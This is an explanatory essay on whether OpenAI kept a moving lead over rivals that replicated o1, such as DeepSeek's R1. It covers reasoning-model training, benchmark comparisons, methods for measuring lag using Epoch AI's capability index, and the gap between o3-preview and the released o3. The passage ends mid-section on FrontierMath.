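# Did OpenAI keep a moving lead over the teams that replicated o1?

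## o1, its replicators and the reply that OpenAI had already moved on

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first reasoning model on the market, meaning a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Within months other teams had built similar models. The best known, R1, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 and scored close to the full version of o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

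Many commentators took DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that OpenAI had gained very little by being first. Others answered that DeepSeek had matched a model OpenAI had already surpassed, because OpenAI had announced a stronger one, o3, in December 2024. On this view OpenAI held a moving lead, which a company keeps by advancing again before, or soon after, its rivals match its last step. The two sides disagree partly about dates and scores, which anyone can check, and partly about how much a lead of a few months matters.

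### How a reasoning model works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With language models, grading is usually the hard part, since no simple program can tell a good essay from a bad one. Mathematics and programming problems are easier to grade because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against test cases.

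In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, OpenAI described large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but gave almost no technical detail, so outsiders had to guess at the method. The computer scientist Sasha Rush and a co-author had set out four possible methods in order of difficulty. After R1 appeared, Rush remarked that the easiest, guess and check, had turned out to be enough. (The remark is in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.) His remark is about how DeepSeek built R1, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 the same way.

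DeepSeek did publish its method, in a paper by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question the model writes 16 complete attempts. A checker gives each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for keeping to the required format, and ignores the quality of the reasoning in between. The program then works out how much better or worse than its siblings each attempt did:

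$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its "advantage". Suppose all 16 attempts follow the required format, so the format part of the reward cancels out. If four of them reach the right answer and get 1, while the other twelve get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program makes the four correct chains of thought somewhat more probable and the other twelve somewhat less, while limiting how much one update can change the model.

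If all 16 attempts get the answer wrong, they all get the same correctness score and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves hard problems some of the time. This may be why nobody got it to work much earlier. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (2025) mentions that the researcher Dibya Ghosh spent six months on a similar training set-up two years before R1 and found that the models of the day were not ready for it.

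DeepSeek first applied the method to a model called R1-Zero, without any worked examples written by people. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its chains of thought grew longer and it began to recheck its own steps, although Guo and colleagues had rewarded neither. In his review of the year 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described such models as developing strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans". R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-thought. To make R1, a tidier version, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

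A reasoning model can also become more accurate by using more computation when it answers. OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the computation used in training and, separately, in answering, and accuracy rose in both charts. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, averaged 12%. A reasoning model's score means little unless one knows how much computation went into the answers, and comparisons between companies can easily go wrong if they ignore this.

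### From o1-preview to R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published scores for both it and the unreleased full model. On the AIME, with one attempt per problem, o1-preview scored 44.6% and the full o1 scored 74.4%. So from the first day, the model customers could use was well behind one that OpenAI had shown. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

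The first replicators, meaning teams outside OpenAI that built a reasoning model comparable to one OpenAI had already shown, appeared in November. DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, which displayed its full chain of thought. *Reasoning Revealed* (2024), in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that by DeepSeek's own account the model beat o1-preview on three of six reasoning tests, including the AIME, where it scored 52.5% against 44.6%. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model, the same month. On those figures, DeepSeek had passed o1-preview on contest mathematics in a little over two months, but it was still more than 20 points short of the score OpenAI had published in September for the full o1.

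OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, according to Brain Drip's course notes, *OpenAI o1*. On 20 December it announced o3, which scored well above o1, but did not release it. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same month. R1 came about four months after o1-preview, less than seven weeks after the full o1, and one month after the announcement of o3. All three intervals are correct, so people could make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing which one to cite.

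In the abstract of the first version of its paper, which Mowshowitz reproduces, DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed comparably to o1-1217, the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The results on four of the tests were as follows:

| Test | Content | o1-1217 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics, % correct | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions, % correct | 75.7 | 71.5 |
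| Codeforces | programming contests, rating | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | faults in real software, % fixed | 48.9 | 49.2 |

The models are practically level on three of the four benchmarks. An AIME paper has 15 problems, so R1's advantage there is about a tenth of one problem. The two Codeforces ratings correspond to beating 96.6% and 96.3% of human competitors. On GPQA Diamond, however, R1 was 4.2 points behind, and its 71.5% was also below the 73.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview in September. Other results in the same comparison were mixed. R1 led on LiveCodeBench, another programming test (65.9% to 63.4%), but trailed on Aider-Polyglot, which involves editing code in several languages (53.3% to 61.7%), and by a wider margin on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% to 47.0%).

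Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek compared their own measurements of R1 with OpenAI's published figures for o1, because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult. The two companies may not have tested under the same conditions. Mowshowitz, going by users' reports as well as test scores, judged R1 "a notch below o1", which seems about right. DeepSeek had reproduced o1's ability in contest mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check and the training method works best, but not everything else about the model.

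It had also done so cheaply. According to a revised edition of DeepSeek's paper, the extra training that turned its existing model, V3, into R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, or $294,000 at rental prices. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and V3 itself, whose final training run cost about $5.5 million by DeepSeek's account. Even so, it is very little compared with what OpenAI must have spent over several years of research.

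OpenAI had a different explanation for the speed. It accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms of service through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Mowshowitz, who reported the accusation in *DeepSeek Don’t Panic* (2025), found it more funny than serious. DeepSeek replied that V3's training data included ordinary web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such text deliberately. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, could not rule out distillation. But he told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without it. If he is right, a rival with a strong starting model could have replicated o1 without any access to it.

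### What people said in January and February 2025

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued on 27 January 2025 that R1 showed OpenAI had no "special sauce that can't be replicated" (quoted in Gruber, 2025). Until then, in his view, o1 had been the clearest sign that OpenAI led the market, because it was the only reasoning model anyone could buy.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, gave a reason to expect the same thing to happen again. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Ball argued that reasoning is an algorithm, a matter of some lines of code, and that "There is no moat in such things." (A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out.) Ball had bet that a Chinese team would replicate o1 within three months of its release, and Mowshowitz, who had seen Ball make the bet, gave Ball full credit for it. But Ball's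 claim was narrower than many that circulated that week. The same post denied that R1 meant the end of America's lead or that computing power had stopped mattering. A rival can rediscover an algorithm or learn it from a leak without gaining the data centres of the company that developed it.

Several people replied, in slightly different forms, that OpenAI had already moved on. Mowshowitz, the most direct of them, argued that R1 was behind o1 and further behind "the future o3-mini and o3", and that OpenAI was about to overtake the current class of models with o3-mini in a week or two and with o3 after that. He also thought "no moats" was too strong. Once o1 existed, he wrote, similar models were only a matter of time, but nobody should have expected one this good this soon. That last remark slightly weakens his own argument. If a well-informed observer was surprised by how quickly DeepSeek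 arrived, OpenAI's lead was shorter than it had looked in September, whatever the company had in preparation.

*China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, judged that R1 was "not a true match for OpenAI's o1, let alone the upcoming o3", but that the evidence had shifted towards large leads being hard to keep, though perhaps only while reasoning models were new. The essay also recalls the muted reception of V3 in December 2024. V3 had roughly caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, but the field had already moved on to o1 and o3. A month later DeepSeek had a reasoning model too, and the reply was that OpenAI had moved on to o3. The reply isn't dishonest, and it may have been correct both times. But people can repeat it after every match by naming the next model, so it needs some measurement behind it before it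 counts as evidence.

Dario Amodei made a different argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), which he wrote to defend American limits on chip sales to China. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He conceded that R1 "essentially replicates what OpenAI has done with o1", at similar scale and with similar results. He explained that reinforcement learning of this kind had only just begun, and that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for the moment any company with a strong starting model could afford to compete. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as companies raised their spending on this stage of training to hundreds of millions of dollars and then to billions. His argument rests on later steps costing more than most followers could pay, whether or not OpenAI had already moved on.

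Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the most to gain from saying that OpenAI had moved on, and he did say it, but he also said that its lead was shrinking. In December 2024 he had come close to the claim when he wrote that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new. On 31 January 2025 he and five colleagues answered questions on Reddit. One user asked how DeepSeek's "very impressive model" changed OpenAI's plans, according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve Been on the Wrong Side of History*. Altman called it a very good model and said that OpenAI would produce better ones, "but we will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", as Fortune (2025) also reported. The full o3 was still some months from release, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*.

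### Three claims inside the reply

The reply that OpenAI had already moved on is persuasive only if OpenAI was ahead on each date, the lag stayed roughly constant, and the lead was large enough to matter. Any one of these conditions could be false even if the other two were true.

The claim that OpenAI was ahead on each date looks like the easiest to check. In January 2025 it was true if o3 counts from its announcement. It is much less clear if only models that people could use count, because then the comparison is between R1 and o1, which scored almost the same on three of the four tests above. Ball also passed on a rumour that Google and Anthropic already had unreleased models as good as o3 or better. If that was true, OpenAI was ahead of DeepSeek but not of everyone. The claim also has to hold on later dates, after o3 came out, after the next open-weight model, and so on through 2026.

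The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. A company can stay in front for years while the lag behind it shrinks from a year to a week, so being ahead on each date doesn't show that the lag held steady. The people quoted above disagreed about the lag at the time. Altman expected a smaller lead than in the past, while Amodei's argument implies that followers would fall further behind once training became expensive. Amodei also gave a figure for V3 rather than R1. He said V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, counting from when each company trained its model. R1 came four months after o1-preview, which looks short by comparison. That may have been the start of a trend, or the kind of lucky moment for followers that Amodei described.

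Whether the lead was large enough to matter depends on its purpose. For a person choosing a chatbot, a few months may be worth very little. The journalist Joe Weisenthal, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had switched to DeepSeek overnight and said the cost of switching was basically zero. For governments, a lead could matter far more. Amodei thought that if only the United States and its allies had the most powerful systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to build better ones. Mowshowitz read this as a call to seek a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. But Amodei was writing about countries and about systems far more capable than o3, and he did not say how long the temporary lead would have to last.

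## How to calculate a lead that moves

A fair test of OpenAI's lead settles the method first and then applies it to every release in the same way. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a scale, meaning a test or a combination of tests on which to score both the leader's models and the followers'.
2. Date the leader's step, usually by the day it released a model that scored higher than any before it.
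3. Decide what counts as a match. The follower may have to equal the leader's score, or may only have to come so close that measurement error could explain the difference.
4. Date the match, by the day a follower first released a model that meets this standard.
5. Subtract the leader's date from the follower's.

Only the subtraction is free of judgement. Even the dates can cause trouble, since OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it.

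### Lag and capability gap

On a graph with dates along the bottom and capability up the side, one rising line shows the best model the leader has released so far, and a lower line shows the follower's best. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, and the vertical distance is the capability gap, which is the difference in score on a single date.

A simple formula connects them. Let $C(t)$ be the leader's best score at time $t$ and $F(t)$ the follower's. If the follower trails by $L$ years, its score today is the score the leader had $L$ years ago, so $F(t) = C(t-L)$. If the leader gained $g$ points a year over that stretch, then

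$$\text{gap} = C(t) - F(t) = C(t) - C(t-L) = gL$$

A follower half a year behind a leader that gains 14 points a year is 7 points behind. If the leader gains only 6 points a year, the same lag leaves the follower 3 points behind. The gap in points can therefore more than double while the lag in time stays the same, so a widening gap doesn't by itself show that followers are taking longer to catch up.

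Those two rates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results for AI models. In September 2026, it estimated that the frontier (the best model available on each date) had risen by 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since the first reasoning models appeared. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 ECI points a year.

The formula can also be reversed to find a lag, by dividing a gap by the leader's rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reasoned this way about the leading companies in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. On the paper's scale, which uses much smaller units, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which puts the models within about four and a half months of each other. The conversion assumes fairly steady progress, and it can mislead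 if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

A single test is a poor way to measure the lead. R1 matched o1 on contest mathematics but was well behind it on obscure facts, so the measured lag would depend on the test chosen. A test also stops being useful for comparison once the leader and the follower both score close to 100%, which often happens within months.

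The ECI deals with the second problem by combining many tests of differing difficulty. It borrows a technique called item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability $C$, and each test has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score of a model on a test is

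$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper test separates models well when their capability is near its difficulty, but models far above that level all score near 100%, and models far below it all score near zero.

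An invented example shows how two models can be compared without taking the same test. Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 50% on A and 27% on B. By the formula, B is 10 points harder than A, so if A has a difficulty of 140, B has a difficulty of 150. Model Y, which took only A, scores 73%, and model Z, which took only B, scores 50%. Both come out with a capability of 150. Y and Z can be compared because X took both tests, which puts the two difficulties on the same scale.

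Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from the scores rather than setting them by hand. Its launch post for the index explained that a model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult tests, and a test rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because these ratings depend on each other, a computer finds all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of scores. The current table covers 59 tests and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs scores on at least four tests to get a rating. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales tests on which guessing would earn marks and tests with known errors in their answers. If a model has several settings for how long it thinks, Epoch AI takes the best score on each test. The ECI therefore rates a reasoning model at close to its strongest, regardless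 of what the answers cost to produce.

Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a 10-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. The evaluator METR measures that length by how long the task takes a human.

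The first problem remains, because the ECI still treats capability as one number. Ho and colleagues said that this is not true of real models and that they chose it for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's Claude models, given their overall capability, did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A follower can therefore match the leader's ECI score with different strengths. That seems acceptable for a general claim about who is ahead, but the score would be a poor guide for someone who needs one particular skill.

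### Why scores from different editions do not mix

Test scores alone don't determine the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does dividing every capability and difficulty by some number and multiplying the slopes by the same number. Epoch AI fixes the scale with its two reference models. Every other model's estimated capability can still change when new results arrive, even if none of them are for that model, because they change the estimated difficulty of the tests it took.

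The shifts can be large enough to matter. Epoch AI's October 2025 edition gave o3 a score of 144.16 at its high-effort setting. The May 2026 edition gave o3 147.27, and the September 2026 edition gave it 147.06. OpenAI had not changed the model, but Epoch AI had added data and stopped rating each effort setting separately. At 14 points a year, the 3.1-point difference between the first two editions is equal to about 2.7 months of progress. Comparing o3's old score with a follower's new one would introduce an error of that size.

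A match can even appear from nowhere. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, and these are its scores beside those of o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model:

| ECI edition | Updated R1 | o3-mini (high effort) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 139.63 | 140.39 | −0.76 |
| May 2026 | 142.19 | 141.63 | +0.56 |

R1 comes out 1.8 points ahead if its score is taken from the later edition and o3-mini's from the earlier one, but that lead appears in neither edition. The safe rule is to take all the scores for a comparison from one edition and redo the whole comparison when a new edition comes out.

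### What counts as a match

The table also shows why the third step of the procedure is hard. R1 is behind in one edition and ahead in the other, but the models are less than a point apart in both, and the 90% interval around each score in the May edition is about 9 points wide.

A strict match requires the follower's estimated score to equal or exceed the leader's. This is easy to apply, but very small changes in the estimates can decide the result. A statistical tie is a looser standard that also accepts a lower score if the difference is within the measurement error. Epoch AI has counted ties as matches in its studies of open-weight models. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, with a score of 125 against 126.

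Counting ties as matches favours the follower, because the leader keeps its lead only if its model is fairly clearly better in the data. If an open model has results on only a handful of tests, its score is very uncertain, which makes an early tie more likely. A strict match treats the two sides more evenly but ignores the uncertainty in the estimates. It seems best to calculate the lag both ways and report both results.

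### Lag at release and running lag

There is one more choice, about when to measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an analysis based on a different index from the company Artificial Analysis, measures on the day an open model comes out. If a record-setting open model appears on date $D$, and closed models first reached its score on date $T$, the lag at release is

$$\text{lag at release} = D - T$$

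The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, in June 2026. Its lag was 3.4 months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same level in March. As noted in the analysis, this is not the distance to the current frontier, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points higher on the same index.

After release day the lag keeps growing. Until followers produce something better, their best model stays where it is and falls another day behind with each day that passes. The lag measured on any later day is the running lag. An invented history makes the difference clear:

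| Day | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader releases a model | 150 |
| 100 | Leader releases a model | 156 |
| 160 | Follower releases a model | 153 |
| 200 | Leader releases a model | 162 |
| 260 | Follower releases a model | 159 |

Suppose both sides continue this way, with one release each every 100 days. The follower reaches 153 on day 160 and 159 on day 260, and each time the leader has been above that score for 60 days, so the lag at release is always 60 days. But just before day 260, the follower's best score is still 153, which the leader passed almost 160 days earlier. The running lag climbs from 60 to 160 days and drops back to 60 with each new release. Its average is 110 days, which is the lag at release plus half the time between the follower's releases.

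Another measure is how long each of the leader's models stayed unmatched. The model with 156 points came out on day 100, and the follower first matched it 160 days later, on day 260, with 159 points. The same history therefore gives 60, 110 or 160 days, depending on the measure. All three are correct, so an advocate for either side could pick the one that suited the argument. The lag at release shows how far behind new open models are when they arrive. The average running lag is the right figure for someone who can only use open models and wants to know how far behind they are on an ordinary day.

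The average lag of 110 days also fits the formula for the gap. Between days 160 and 260, the follower is 3 points behind for 40 days and 9 points behind for 60 days, an average of 6.6 points. The leader gains 6 points every 100 days, so in 110 days it gains 6.6 points. The lag at release, 60 days, would give 3.6 points, which is much too low.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier, meaning the best publicly available models from any company that keeps its weights private. Judging by Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists the organisation's work on the subject, this was still its latest estimate on the general index in late November. Edwards and Emberson measured a running lag and counted ties as matches. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 they did the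 following:

1. They found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
2. They compared it with each model that had led the field in the past, and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.
3. They counted the days since that date.

Then they averaged the daily figures.

They defined "significantly better" using a method called the bootstrap. They drew test results at random from the real set, allowing the same result to be drawn more than once, and refitted the whole index. They did this many times, and each run gave every model a slightly different score. If the open model beat an old leader in at least 5% of the runs, they treated it as having plausibly caught up.

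On 1 May 2026, for example, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with 151.60 points in the edition they used. The first model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with 153.45. Counting from the day before that release gives a strict lag of 165 days. But the two scores are less than 2 points apart and each is uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 may well count as tied with Gemini 3 Pro. The count would then start on the last day before a significantly better model came out. If that model was GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December, the lag falls by 23 days to 142.

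The lag averaged four months over the whole period, or six with a strict match. The capability gap averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The formula lets us check these figures against each other. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. That is much closer to the strict figure of six months than to the headline figure of four, which would imply a gap of less than 5 points. Even the low end of the interval, 7 points, corresponds to six months. This check breaks the rule about mixing editions, because the rate comes from the September edition of the index and the gap from the May edition. But the rate is nearly the same in the May edition, where the frontier rose from 154.19 with GPT-5.2 Pro to 159.35 with GPT-5.5 Pro in 133 days, or about 14 points a year.

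The mismatch comes from a difference in method, not a mistake by Edwards and Emberson. They calculated the gap from the raw scores, with no allowance for ties, whereas the four-month lag resolves every uncertainty in favor of open models. Four months is better read as a cautious minimum, the part of the lag that measurement error can't easily explain. Six months seems a better estimate of how far behind open models were in early 2026.

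Edwards and Emberson gave two reasons why the true lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. And companies with closed models do not always release their best ones, so the comparison leaves out their unreleased models. The May edition also had no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026, but this did not make the lag look longer, because the model scored below Kimi K2.6 in the September edition.

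The frontier in this study is also not OpenAI's alone. OpenAI held it on 1 May, but Google held it for part of the previous November. OpenAI's best model can never rank above the best closed model from any company, so on the same scale and under the same match rule, OpenAI's lead over open models can be shorter than the closed frontier's lead but not longer. The four and six months are therefore upper limits on OpenAI's own lead, not counting anything it had not released.

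### The estimate from October 2025

Emberson's earlier estimate for Epoch AI, published in October 2025, covered the period since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The intervals are wide partly because the lag varied so much. DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to tie with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

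He counted ties as matches here too, but averaged over scores instead of days, measuring the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score. In the invented history above, both methods give 110 days. They differ when releases are uneven, because averaging over days gives a lot of weight to a long wait between releases, while averaging over scores gives a lot of weight to a large jump in score.

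The lag may have grown a little, stayed the same or shrunk between the two studies, which estimated it at 3.5 months and then four. Epoch AI described the newer figure as slightly larger, but the studies used different editions of the index and different ways of averaging, and four months is well inside the earlier interval. Emberson also warned that the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, because some recent open models, including MiniMax-M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did not yet have enough test results for a score.

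The lag and the gap don't match in the earlier study either. At the faster rate of 14 points a year, a 7-point gap equals a lag of six months, but the study's lag is three and a half. For most of 2023 and 2024 the frontier rose more slowly than 14 points a year, so the same gap would equal more than six months. The tie rule probably makes the lag look shorter here too than the scores alone would suggest.

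A third study by Epoch AI, of American and Chinese models since 2023, gives some idea of how much these choices matter. It measured the lag day by day and counted two models as equal if they were within 1 ECI point of each other, a much stricter standard than a statistical tie. The average lag was seven months, with a range from 4 to 14. That is twice Emberson's 3.5 months, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Some of the difference is real, because Llama 3.1-405B closed the gap for open models but not for Chinese ones. Much of the rest probably comes from the stricter standard.

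## Which o3 to count: the December 2024 preview or the April 2025 release

How long rivals took to match o3 depends on which of two dates we count from. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The choice is harder because the model changed between those dates. The version OpenAI demonstrated in December, known as o3-preview, never went on sale and scored higher than the o3 that customers got.

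### What OpenAI showed in December

OpenAI presented o3-preview in a short live video, which Willison (2024) covered as it happened in *Live blog*. Outside researchers could apply to test the new models for safety, but nobody else could use them. Altman said OpenAI planned to launch the smaller o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 "shortly after that".

These were the main results:

| Test | o1 | o3-preview |
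|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, % correct | 32 | 75.7 and 87.5 |
| FrontierMath, % correct | under 2 (best of any model) | just over 25 |
| Codeforces, rating | 1891 | 2727 |
| SWE-bench Verified, % fixed | 48.9 | 71.7 |
| AIME 2024, % correct | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, % correct | 78.0 | 87.7 |

The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so the puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge. Most are easy for people, but GPT-4o solved 5% of them.

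At the other extreme, Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that typically take a specialist several hours and have definite answers that a program can check. R1 roughly matched o1 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and Codeforces, which tests contest programming. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), estimated that a Codeforces rating of 2727 would put o3 among the best 200 or so human competitors.

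OpenAI got some of these scores from multiple attempts per problem. The December chart showed o1's AIME score as 83%, which came from a vote among 64 attempts, rather than its single-attempt average, so o3-preview's 96.7% probably also came from a vote. The two 2024 AIME papers contain 30 problems, and 29 correct answers would give 96.7%, which also suggests one final answer per problem rather than an average over many attempts. R1's 79.8% was an average over single attempts, so comparing it with 96.7% probably makes OpenAI's lead look larger than it was. According to Interconnects, the Codeforces rating also came from a vote, but OpenAI did not disclose the number of attempts.

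The ARC-AGI-1 results are much better documented, because ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, verified them. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs on 100 puzzles that are not public. o3-preview scored 75.7% in the first run, with 6 attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% in the second, with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computation. The first run would cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560 at the price OpenAI later set for o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

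The extra money paid for more attempts, not longer thinking in each one. The cheap run used 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the expensive one used 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra attempts raised the score by about 12 points. A rival with enough money could also run more attempts with its own model, so the 87.5% partly reflects how much OpenAI was willing to spend.

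The 75.7% is harder to dismiss. The best ordinary setting of o1 had scored 32%, and even o1 pro, which uses more computation, had reached only about 50%. But OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, and the 100 test puzzles were separate, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and couldn't tell how much it had helped. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 also did not require a model as general as o3, since ARC Prize said that a large combination of low-compute programs from its own competition could score 81% on another private set of puzzles.

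Chollet and Lambert disagreed about how o3 worked. Chollet speculated that it searched through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging which were promising. Lambert saw no evidence of such a search, and thought the simplest explanation was o1's method on a larger scale, with voting among the attempts. If Lambert was right, a team that had replicated o1 already knew most of what it needed to build something like o3, and its main problem was finding enough computing power.

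### What OpenAI sold in April

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. Developers and most paying ChatGPT users got both that day, though some developers had to verify their organisations first. Free users could try o4-mini. OpenAI said it had increased the computation for both reinforcement learning and answering about tenfold and was still seeing clear gains. It had also trained the models to search the web, run code and work with images during their chains of thought.

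ARC Prize tested the new models within days. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it listed five differences between the o3 on sale and o3-preview, based on what OpenAI had told it:

- The released o3 is a different model.
- It accepts images, whereas o3-preview handled only text.
- Users cannot give it as much computation as OpenAI gave o3-preview.
- OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products.
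- OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC-AGI-1, although it has probably seen some of the puzzles, since many are public.

The scores on ARC-AGI-1 were much lower than in December:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 42% |

At medium effort, o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%, well below 75.7%. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 puzzles before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those right. That looks close to the December result, but ARC Prize left it off the leaderboard because o3 tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. Epoch AI's *o3-pro* later gave a more complete result, with the released o3 scoring 61% on ARC-AGI-1 and o3-pro, which OpenAI launched in June 2025, scoring 59%.

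So even OpenAI's strongest product of June 2025 had not matched the score from o3-preview's cheaper run. This is a problem if we hold followers to the December scores, because by that standard OpenAI itself was still trailing o3-preview on this test six months later.

The drop was smaller on tests of science and software. Epoch AI's *o3* lists 82% on GPQA Diamond for the released model, against the 87.7% OpenAI announced in December, and 62% on SWE-bench Verified, against 71.7%. Some of the difference may come from how the two organisations ran the tests. The released o3 was still clearly better than o1, though by less than OpenAI had shown in December. Epoch AI rates it at 147 on the ECI, compared with 141 for o1, and ARC Prize called o3 at medium effort the strongest publicly available model it had tested.

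### Why o3 fell from 25% to 10% on FrontierMath

The FrontierMath result caused the most argument. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that o4-mini scored higher, between 15% and 19%.

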